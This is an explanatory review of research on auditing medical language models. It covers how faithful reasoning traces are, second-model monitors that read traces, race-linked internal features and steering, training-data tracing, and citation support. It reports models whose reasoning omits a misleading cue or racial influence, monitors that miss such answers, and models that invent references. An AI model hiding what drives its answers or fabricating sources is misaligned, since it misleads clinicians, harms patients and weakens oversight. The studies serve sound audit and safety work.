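False evidence may change how the model reads the case from the start, while an assertion may mainly affect its choice at the end. But models often settle on an answer late even when nobody has misled them, and the experiment had no ordinary traces for comparison. It also covered only one small model and only traces that hid the cue, so the timing result needs further research.

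### Does the written reasoning matter at all?

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited both the cases and the reasoning. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and generated about 364,000 answers.

For their main measure, the researchers changed the patient's age or sex, negated a symptom or reversed a word for severity, then recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. The table shows results for the 11 open models, because the researchers had stored only the answers from the other three.

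| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate and treat it as evidence that the reasoning has little influence on the answer. One of their examples does look like a failure, because Llama 3.1 8B kept reasoning about acute mountain sickness after they changed a question about preventing it to ask about the chronic form.

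But much of the 72.9% may be harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of them the edit had not clearly invalidated the original answer or the case for keeping it. An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable. The reasoning's failure to mention the edit may also be harmless, since a doctor who thinks a detail is irrelevant may not write about it either. In an audit for racial bias, changing the patient's race would ideally affect neither the reasoning nor the answer.

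The 16.6% is more worrying because in those cases the edit changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention the edit. These cases make up 85% of changed answers. Some probably come from weak models that react to any change in wording. Meditron-7B, which got only 24% of the original questions right, changed its answer without mentioning the edit in 52.5% of its cases.

Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning traces by cutting them in half, deleting steps, reordering steps or altering numbers, then had the model continue. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Nine open models were also about as accurate when told to answer without reasoning first, with a median difference of 0.4 points.

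These two results are stronger evidence than the decoupling rate that the models didn't need their written reasoning for these questions. They don't show that the reasoning was misleading. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "decorative" to mean only that the text does not drive the answer. The model also still had the question, so it could work out the answer again after its reasoning was damaged.

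The R1-14B experiment shows that a trace can nevertheless affect the answer, since part of one was enough to produce the wrong answer on a clean prompt. A model may not need its reasoning to answer a question, yet still follow that reasoning when it is wrong.

Most of the 14 models are also small or old. The open ones have about 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the commercial ones are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A newer model working through a long hospital record may depend on its trace far more than these models did when answering exam questions.

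### Why correct answers can look less faithful

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 exam questions, had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer, and then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer 21.2% of the time when the original answer was correct and 39.8% of the time when it was wrong.

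Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterward. A simpler explanation is that losing one clue changes a weakly supported answer more easily than a well-supported one. This fits their other results, in which removing a clue changed more answers on hard questions and on questions where the model already gave different answers when asked again.

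Some of the changes may have occurred because the models' answers vary between runs. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs with nothing removed, so the fact that its answer changed after 28% of removals is hardly informative. MedGemma gave the same answer in 96% of repeated runs but changed its answer after 23% of removals, so the removals clearly had some effect.

In the researchers' worked example, three concepts passed the test. Two of them, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are diagnoses that the printed case description doesn't name, so it is unclear what removing them changed.

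In the same study, pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. This low overlap may mostly reflect differences in wording rather than different reasons for the answer, because a single model's lists overlapped by just 3% to 14% from one run to the next.

### Can reasoning be honest if it leaves out the cue?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's reasoning is unfaithful when it leaves out a cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

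This view has some merit, because no explanation lists every influence. A hint might lead a model to reconsider option B and produce real medical reasons for it. If those reasons then determine the answer, the trace is accurate but incomplete. The R1-14B experiment is consistent with this, because the written sentences could produce the wrong answer without the cue.

But this defense is little help to the doctor with the chest-pain patient. Suppose the word "Black" makes the model slightly more likely, at each of many steps, to write about the lifting instead of the smoking. Every sentence in the trace could be true, and the advice to rest could follow from them, yet the doctor could not detect the bias by reading it.

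In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure two properties that people often confuse in this debate. They test faithfulness by checking whether a reasoning trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related cases. Monitorability is whether a reader of the trace can detect that something in the prompt changed the answer. A doctor worried about hidden bias needs monitorability, whether or not the trace counts as faithful in some narrower sense.

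The influence of a patient's race is probably harder to detect in a trace than the influence of a hint. A hint is a separate sentence that the model can refer to directly, as in "the prompt says the answer is B". Race is part of the case, so a trace can repeat "a 45-year-old Black man" in its opening summary without revealing that race affected the answer. None of these studies used race as a cue, and when researchers altered race inside a model, its explanations never mentioned it. The 81% to 98% rate for traces therefore can't be assumed to apply to racial bias.

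### Using a second model as a monitor

Few doctors have time to read a long trace for every patient, but software could do it. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave GPT-4.1 mini the original question, without the cue, and either the trace or the response. The model rated from 0 to 100 how likely something outside the clinical evidence was to have influenced the answer. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of answers to questions with no cue would trigger the alarm.

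| Text the monitor read | Misled answers caught, general instructions | Misled answers caught, with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b trace | 46% | 78% |
| R1-14B trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B response | 18% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b response | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 response | 11% | 19% |

The guidance described typical signs of a misled answer, such as a conclusion that the reasoning doesn't support. The researchers wrote it using the same data they tested it on, so 78% is probably optimistic, and 46% is the safer figure for a new setting. Misled answers were also harder to catch when the text didn't mention the cue, which is when a doctor would most need the monitor.

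Even the monitor with the best result could raise many false alarms. If a hospital gets 10,000 answers a month and 1% of them are misled, the monitor would catch 78 of the 100 misled answers but also flag 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. About one alarm in seven would be real. Given only GPT-5.4's responses, the monitor would catch 19 misled answers and still raise about 495 false alarms.

Shorter traces could weaken monitoring further, and companies have a reason to shorten them because every token takes time and money to generate. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small open models to reason more briefly, then gave them medical questions with misleading cues, such as a sentence claiming that most colleagues favored a wrong answer. Most of the trained versions lost little monitorability, usually 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The heaviest shortening lowered monitorability by more than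 0.2 in all three models, in one case from 0.87 to 0.62.

Some of the shortened traces omitted the cue. Others kept it, but it looked like confirmation of a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A monitor reading that sentence has little reason to suspect that the colleagues' opinion came before the argument.

### What hidden traces mean for a hospital

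OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the full traces of their leading models, according to Linzmayer and Elhadad. A hospital that builds a tool on one of these models can check its responses, but it can't run the kind of monitor that worked best, which reads the trace. The providers can run such monitors, and the same paper says OpenAI's plan for containing its next frontier model relies on them.

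A hospital could choose an open model instead and keep every trace, but it would give up some accuracy. With no cue, gpt-oss-120b answered 66% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 78%. The open model also followed false cues more often.

The monitor could still miss fewer misled answers from the open model, gpt-oss-120b, than from GPT-5.4. On the 1,153 questions in the monitoring study, a bare assertion misled gpt-oss-120b about 855 times and GPT-5.4 734 times. With guidance, the monitor would miss about 180 of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers when reading its traces, and about 595 of GPT-5.4's when reading its responses. For fabricated evidence the gap is much smaller, with roughly 130 missed for gpt-oss-120b and 200 for GPT-5.4. These estimates rely on the optimistic guided results and on questions designed to mislead, so they aren't enough to determine which model is safer for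 patients.

Hospitals that keep using a closed model could ask the provider to run a trace monitor and report its alarms, though they would have to trust a check they can't inspect. They can also run paired audits on their own cases without needing the model's trace. These audits are more informative than asking the model why it gave its answer when the bias is one that no explanation mentions.

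## Can a model's internals or training data reveal a bias?

Researchers can sometimes find signs of bias by looking inside a model. In two small open models, they found an internal signal that tracked Black patients but also responded to words such as "incarceration". Strengthening this signal made the models predict far more often that a patient would become belligerent. However, switching off such signals did little to reduce racial gaps on realistic medical notes. Training text also links diseases to racial groups in skewed ways, but finding an answer's wording in that text doesn't show what caused the answer. Outsiders can't use either approach on the leading closed models because they don't have access to the models' internals or training data.

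### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a patient's note, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. These numbers, or activations, contain everything the model uses to choose its next token, including anything it has inferred about the patient. They are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many unrelated concepts.

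A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations in a more readable form. It converts a list of activations, h, into a much longer list, z, whose entries are called features. It then rebuilds the original list as

h ≈ Wz + b,

where W and b are numbers the autoencoder learned in training. Training rewards it for rebuilding h accurately while keeping nearly all the features at zero for any one token. Because so few are active at once, many features correspond to a recognizable topic. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. They can then raise it or set it to zero, rebuild the activations and see how the model's answer changes.

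The labels can be wrong for medical text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that was active in hospital notes about replacement heart valves. They had another language model write new labels from clinical text.

### A feature that tracks Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace studied two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features each. They ran discharge summaries from a Boston hospital through the models and recorded each feature's highest value in each summary. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from those values whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other clues.

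In both models, the feature that best predicted race was active on terms such as "African-American". If one summary came from a Black patient and one from a white patient, this feature alone would rank the Black patient's higher 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one. Guessing would give 50%, so the feature is only a moderate predictor of race.

The feature was also active on some conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More worryingly, it was active on mentions of cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. A feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a similar pattern. Seeing what activates a feature helps an auditor, who would otherwise have to guess which stereotypes to test. Here it gave a reason to check whether the models treat Black patients as violent.

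### Raising the feature

To check this, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They then asked again while raising the feature, a technique called steering. If r is the feature's position in the list, the change is

z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α × z_max,

where z_max is the largest value of any feature for that input and α sets the strength. All other features stay the same. The new activations are h′ = Wz′ + b, and the model continues from there. With α at 0.03, as in the smaller model, a largest value of 200 would mean adding 6 to the feature.

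The share of patients classified as at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 points in the larger one.

None of the explanations mentioned race, based on a search for words such as "Black" and "racial". One cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. The prompt had told the models to state the patient's race first, then answer yes or no, then give their reasoning. With the feature raised, the smaller model always stated that the patient was Black, and the larger one did so 78% of the time. Ahsan and Wallace call the explanations a chain of thought, but the models wrote them after answering, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning written before the answer would have mentioned race.

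The 51 and 80 points also don't measure how much the answer would change if a doctor typed "Black" into a note. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength on 100 other summaries, looking for a high rate of "yes" answers in fluent text. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so raising it may have added a suggestion of violence as well as race. The comparison with white patients is uneven because the researchers had to use features from later layers.

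### Switching the feature off

If a feature contributes to a bias, setting it to zero might reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on invented patients, generating 500 cases for each condition. They compared it with a prompt telling the model to avoid demographics that merely reflected stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Prompt | Feature off |
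|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching the feature off lowered the share of Black patients more than the prompt did for all three conditions. A lower share isn't necessarily more accurate, because two of these conditions are more common among Black patients.

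The researchers then tested the models on more realistic tasks. They added "African-American" or "white" to real hospital notes and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also asked whether patients in the Q-Pain cases should get pain medication. This time they switched off every feature they had identified as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

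They measured bias using the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". The "Yes" score minus the "No" score gives the log-odds of a "Yes", and the racial gap is the log-odds for the Black patient minus the log-odds for the white patient.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before | Effect of switching features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | +0.15 | None |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | +0.18 | Smaller by 0.03 |
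| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | +0.51 | Smaller by 0.05 |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 2B | +0.17 | None |
| Pain medication | Gemma 2 9B | −0.20 | None |

Suppose a model had a 50% chance of answering "yes" to the fibroids question for a white patient. With a gap of 0.51, the chance would be 62% for an otherwise identical Black patient, and switching the features off would lower it only to 61%. Switching them off in five layers at once didn't help noticeably. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, but overcorrected in the cocaine task.

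Ahsan and Wallace suggest that when the model reads realistic notes, its information about race may be spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing all of it could also remove information the model needs for a diagnosis. This result matters more for a hospital than the result on invented patients, because a clinical tool has to read real notes.

The study examines only Gemma 2 in detail, and it covers only two racial groups and notes from one hospital. Both models are small and date from 2024, so a larger model might represent race differently.

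### Copying gender or race into a model

In activation patching, which doesn't require an autoencoder, a researcher saves some of the model's activations from one prompt and uses them to replace the corresponding activations as the model processes another. If the answer to the second prompt changes, the saved activations contain information that can affect it.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for demographic bias in the internals of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real US patients. They then saved the model's activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them into one middle layer while the model invented new patients. The activations had no effect at their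 original strength, but when they were at least doubled, every invented patient was a man. Race was harder to change and seemed to involve several layers.

The team also pasted gender or race into 1,000 real summaries of patients with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white patients. When the researchers wrote the gender or race in the prompt instead, the gaps were 3.6 and 4.3 points. An ordinary paired audit would therefore have found both biases without access to the model's internals, though the racial gap would have looked about half as large.

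### Why steering doesn't show what normally happens

If changing a feature's value changes a model's answer, that doesn't prove the model normally uses the feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a feature in Gemma 2 2B that helps to distinguish names the model knows from names it doesn't. Setting the feature to extreme values made the model decline to answer questions, but setting it to values that occur in ordinary prompts barely changed how often the model declined.

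They propose copying a feature's natural value between matched prompts instead. Suppose a model recommends an ECG for 73% of white patients and 60% of otherwise identical Black patients. A researcher could copy the feature's value from each "Black" prompt into the matching "white" one. If the rate fell from 73% to 69%, the swap would reproduce 4 of the 13 points, about 31% of the gap. Copying values the other way would test how far the model depends on the feature. The belligerence experiment didn't include this test, so it shows that the feature can change predictions, but not how much it contributes to them in ordinary use.

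A model whose answers look fair can also contain internal signals of race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found no racial bias in a model's mortgage decisions, but they could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds by adding an amplified version of the model's internal signal for race. Sparse autoencoders did not isolate a feature responsible for that signal, so an auditor who finds no race feature can't conclude that the model does not use race.

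### Correcting answers without finding the cause

A newer method tries to correct biased answers without first identifying the bias. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B read hospital discharge summaries and judged whether patients had each of 16 diseases. The share of answers that changed when the stated gender was changed ranged from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension.

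Before the model answers, the method measures how strongly each layer favors "yes" or "no". If an early layer and the last one favor the same answer and the preference has grown enough, the method raises that answer's score. If an early preference for "yes" hasn't grown enough, it shifts the answer toward "no". In all other cases, it leaves the answer unchanged.

This reduced the share of answers that changed with gender from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but only from 25.1% to 21.5% across all 16 diseases. For two diseases, the share rose. The method also corrected 17.7% of wrong answers and made 1.3% of correct ones wrong. It needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it wouldn't work on free-text advice. Sakib and colleagues didn't test it on race. It also doesn't show a doctor what influenced the original answer.

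### Diseases and racial groups in training text

Some biases probably come from a model's training text. In *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), researchers counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial and gender groups in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They also had models score sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and ranked the groups by score. For 15 diseases, they could compare these rankings with official US figures.

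The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Five groups make ten pairs, so if seven match and three don't, tau is 0.4. For models trained only on The Pile, tau between the models' rankings and real disease rates was near zero. Their rankings were usually closer to the counts in the training text, though the top-ranked racial group often differed. For other models, including Llama 3, tau against real rates was at most 0.33.

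The comparison with real rates is flawed because it mixes two measures. The official figures were cases per 10,000 people in each group, and Indigenous Americans often had the highest rate. But a sentence about who patients "usually" are describes each group's share of all patients. White Americans can make up most of the patients with a disease even when their rate is lower, so a model that accurately reflects those shares could score badly on this test.

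The favored group also varied with the language of the test sentence. Llama 2 and Mistral models tended to favor the Black group in English and Spanish, and the white group in Chinese and French. This gives auditors a reason to check whether medical advice changes with the language, though it doesn't show that it does.

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, another public collection. Of the racial terms that appeared near a disease, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. Part of the reason may be that writers often mention a patient's race only when the patient isn't white, and that the word "black" can also mean a color.

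This could help explain why models invent too many Black patients, as Docking and colleagues found, but it can't fully explain it. GPT-4 exaggerated the share of Black patients more than the RedPajama text did. It also overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, although the text underrepresented them. RedPajama imitates the training data of an early Llama model and may differ from GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

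Training similar models on different text is a more direct test. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on a healthcare collection overprescribed opioids to some ethnic groups and underprescribed them to elderly patients, while models trained on general web text showed a different pattern. The patterns also varied with the model's design, so the training text wasn't the only influence.

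### Matching an answer to training text

A tool called OLMoTrace searches for the wording of a single answer in a model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of these, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and drops any that lie inside a longer match.
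2. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, would have at most 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the question and answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the software has sorted the training text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words.

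*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the process as attributing memorized content to its source, but Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The same phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without any particular one. The model may also have learned an idea from text with different wording, which exact matching can't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this weakness in code, where renaming variables broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared.

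Matching is even less suited to hidden bias. For the man with chest pain, OLMoTrace might link "rest and a painkiller" to an accurate web page about strained muscles, but the link would not explain why the word "Black" in the prompt made that advice more likely.

To show that certain documents caused the gap between Black and white patients, researchers would have to retrain the model without them and check whether the gap shrank. Repeating this for many sets of documents would be extremely expensive for a large model. Methods such as *TRAK* (2023) try to estimate which training examples caused an output. One test of such methods uses facts that a model gets right only after further training on a known set of texts. A racial bias is harder to trace than such a fact because it may come from small influences in millions of documents.

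### Who can run these checks

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's parameters contain no links to the documents it learned from. Tracing an answer to those documents therefore requires the training data as well as the model. OLMo's developers publish both. Google lets anyone download Gemma's parameters but not its training data, so a hospital could raise or switch off Gemma's features but couldn't search the text it was trained on.

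A hospital can't check a closed model's internals or training data. Chen and colleagues left such models out of Cross-Care because most providers don't release even the token scores that the test needs. Only the provider could run these checks, just as only the provider could monitor hidden reasoning traces.

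## Do the cited sources support what the answer says?

Cited sources often support only part of what an answer says. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 language models on questions from medical guidelines. Most of the models attached a genuine quote to at least 90% of their claims, but even the best model fully supported only 78% of them, and Claude Opus 5 only 37%. Much of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the guidelines, so a claim without full support may still be true, but a doctor would have to go back to the source to find out.

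Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions about a citation:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support this particular claim?
- Is it good enough evidence for this patient and this decision?

### One claim about chest pain

Suppose the muscle-strain answer from the chest-pain case contained this sentence, followed by a link to a guideline on chest-wall pain: "Pain that gets worse with twisting comes from the muscles, so this patient can wait a week before having an ECG."

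The doctor clicks on the link, and a real guideline opens. Its most relevant sentence is "Pain that increases with movement makes a muscular cause more likely." That supports part of the claim, but "more likely" doesn't rule out a heart problem. The guideline also never mentions waiting a week, so it doesn't support the advice that matters most.

Suppose the guideline did advise patients with this kind of pain to wait a week. It would then fully support the claim. But if the advice was based on a study of non-smoking athletes under 30, it would be poor evidence for a 45-year-old smoker whose pain began after he carried boxes upstairs. The guideline, the study and the patient are invented, but real citations can fail in the same ways.

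### Invented references

A model that answers from memory generates references the same way it generates other text, so it can produce a convincing title, author and journal for a paper that doesn't exist. Early chatbots often did this. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined the 115 references in 30 short medical papers written by ChatGPT-3.5. Of these, 47% were invented, 46% were real papers cited with wrong details, and only 7% were correct.

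Newer models still invent references when they can't search the web. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked three models, with web search switched off, for recent papers on ten topics in neurological intensive care (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Of all 300 references, 28.3% were invented and 55.0% had at least one error, counting small ones such as a typo in an author's name.

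About 54% of the invented references had no DOI or PubMed number, the codes that lead to a paper's online record, compared with 26% of the others. A missing identifier was therefore a warning sign, but three of the 85 invented references had a working one, so a link that opens doesn't prove that the cited paper exists.

These rates don't apply to a chatbot that searches before it answers. They also don't measure whether the real papers were relevant. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) found that 49.34% of the model's citations on orthopedic guidelines had fully correct details. The paper calls this an upper bound on their reliability, because it didn't check whether the cited studies supported the claims.

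In *Trust, truth and transparency* (2026), all nine chatbots gave references for surgical information when the prompt requested them, but four gave none otherwise, leaving readers with no sources to check.

### From a citation to an exact quote

SourceCheckup, an automated audit that Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether the web pages a model cites support its medical answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that at least half of the responses lacked full support. Peng and Feng note that this problem also affected models that used retrieval.

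The support rate for whole answers looks worse than the rate for single statements because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If an answer has seven statements, and each independently has a 90% chance of being fully supported, the whole answer has a 48% chance (0.9⁷).

Even when a cited page supports a claim, the doctor still has to find the supporting passage, which may be deep inside a long guideline. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked models to put an exact quote after each claim, so a doctor could check it immediately.

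GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions, three from each of 74 subsections of four American guidelines on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing heart disease. Some asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to discuss a decision with a patient. One model chose the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all 14 models received the same ones, so differences in searching couldn't explain differences in the results. The models were instructed to answer in two or three short sentences.

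The researchers then put every answer through four steps:

1. Software split the answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a clinical claim.
2. Software checked whether a citation covered each claim.
3. It looked for the quote in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for words left out with an ellipsis.
4. A judging model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the question, the claim and its quotes, and nothing else. It decided whether the quotes supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

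The table shows the share of all claims that passed each stage, for eight of the 14 models. The last column also includes claims for which a later search of the same guideline sections found the missing evidence.

| Model | Had a citation | Had an exact quote | Quotes fully supported the claim | Full support after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
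| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The smallest models often made citation errors that prevented any check of whether the source supported the claim. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, which left the earlier claims without any. About 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes did not match the section it cited. Opus 5's quotes were genuine, but they often supported only part of a claim.

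### Why partial support isn't falsehood

One of Opus 5's answers includes a recommendation to talk with a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote beside it contains the same recommendation but doesn't mention 12 weeks, so the judge counted the claim as partly supported. The starting date may still be right, but a reader can't confirm it from the quote.

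Most of Opus 5's shortfall was of this kind. Of its 645 claims with an exact quote, the judge found that the quote fully supported 244, partially supported 399, did not support two and contradicted none.

To see whether the missing evidence existed, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the sections again for passages that covered the unsupported details. It found one for 316 of the 345 partly supported Opus 5 claims with such details, which raised Opus 5's rate from 37.1% to 85.1%. The higher rate may be optimistic because only DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had found the new passages, judged whether they supplied the missing support. Software confirmed that each passage was in the guideline.

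Some partly supported claims are more dangerous than a missing date. A model can turn "should" into "must", or apply a recommendation for people with diabetes to everyone. The judge found 40 exaggerations of strength and nine of scope in Opus 5's claims. A busy doctor could easily miss these exaggerations because the quote and the claim share most of their words.

Full support doesn't make a claim true either. A model can quote an outdated guideline perfectly.

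### How firm is the 37%?

The low score is partly due to the prompt, which asked for a short quote. When the researchers asked for a quote that supported every point in the claim, Opus 5's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. A hospital that builds such a tool could make this change with almost no effort.

Chance also played a part. In two repeat runs with the original prompt, Opus 5 scored about 43%, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%.

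Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences, which need more evidence. About half of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But length doesn't explain the whole gap, because among claims shorter than 25 words, the cited sources supported 81% of GPT-5.4's and 59% of Opus 5's.

The judge appears fairly reliable. Two of the paper's authors labeled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 91% and 89% of them. They accepted every verdict of full support, but considered four or five of the 30 claims it had marked as partly supported to be fully supported. A different judging model, Grok 4.3, was stricter, rating 29.6% of Opus 5's quoted claims and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported, compared with 37.8% and 76.9% from the original judge. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 was large with either judge, though the exact rates differed.

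All these results come from favorable conditions, because the questions came from the guidelines themselves. A real patient may have a problem that the guidelines don't cover.

### Retrieval can improve answers and weaken citations

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *MedCite* that a model doesn't always give better answers and better citations when it reads relevant papers first. They gave Llama 3 8B yes-or-no biomedical questions that also required an explanation. In one condition it answered from memory, and in the other it first received papers from PubMed, a large database of medical research. In both conditions, software then searched PubMed for papers to cite after each statement.

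| | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no answers | 71.4% | 82.9% |
| Statements that their citations fully supported | 59.1% | 49.0% |
| Citations that supported at least part of a statement | 52.9% | 42.8% |

Retrieval made the answers more accurate, but the citations became worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the two citation measures ignore whether a statement is correct or even relevant. An answer that gives bad advice can therefore still get a high citation score if it includes general remarks that are easy to support with a paper, such as "smoking harms the heart."

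They improved the citations with a two-pass method:

1. The software retrieves papers, and the model cites them as it writes the answer.
2. The software searches PubMed again for each finished statement, and a language model picks the papers that fit.
3. The software combines both sets and removes duplicates.

With GPT-4o, the citations fully supported 85% of statements, compared with 54% when the model cited only while writing. Answer accuracy was 92.6% in both cases.

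The second search worked better when it matched exact words than when it matched meaning. For a claim about chlorotoxin, a search by meaning returned a paper on calitoxin. Both are toxins, so their descriptions are similar, but a paper about one can't support a claim about the other. In a test with Llama 3 8B, 78% of statements were fully supported when the search used word matching alone, compared with 66% when it used meaning alone. Searching by words first and then ranking the results by meaning did slightly better than either method alone.

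A paper found after the model has written a claim can show that the claim is right, but not where the model got it. The second search therefore improves source traceability but not reasoning traceability.

The scores also depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as support. Wang and colleagues compared eight candidate judges with doctors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' agreement with doctors on whether citations fully supported a statement ranged from 0.18 to 0.62, while the doctors' agreement with each other was 0.83. The three models trained for medicine were among the weaker judges. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study did better, at 0.81 and 0.86, perhaps because a claim is easier to compare with a short quote than with whole documents.

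### Checking an answer one fact at a time

Attaching better citations leaves a wrong claim in place. Atomic fact-checking tries to correct the claim as well. An atomic fact is the smallest piece of an answer that someone can check on its own. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a system that works in five steps, with GPT-4o doing the writing and judging:

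1. It retrieves seven guideline passages and writes an answer from them.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, it retrieves seven new passages and judges the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

The system would split the invented sentence about chest pain into at least two claims: that pain on twisting comes from the muscles, and that this patient can wait a week for an ECG. If the hospital's guidelines called for an ECG the same day, the system should mark the advice to wait as false and replace it.

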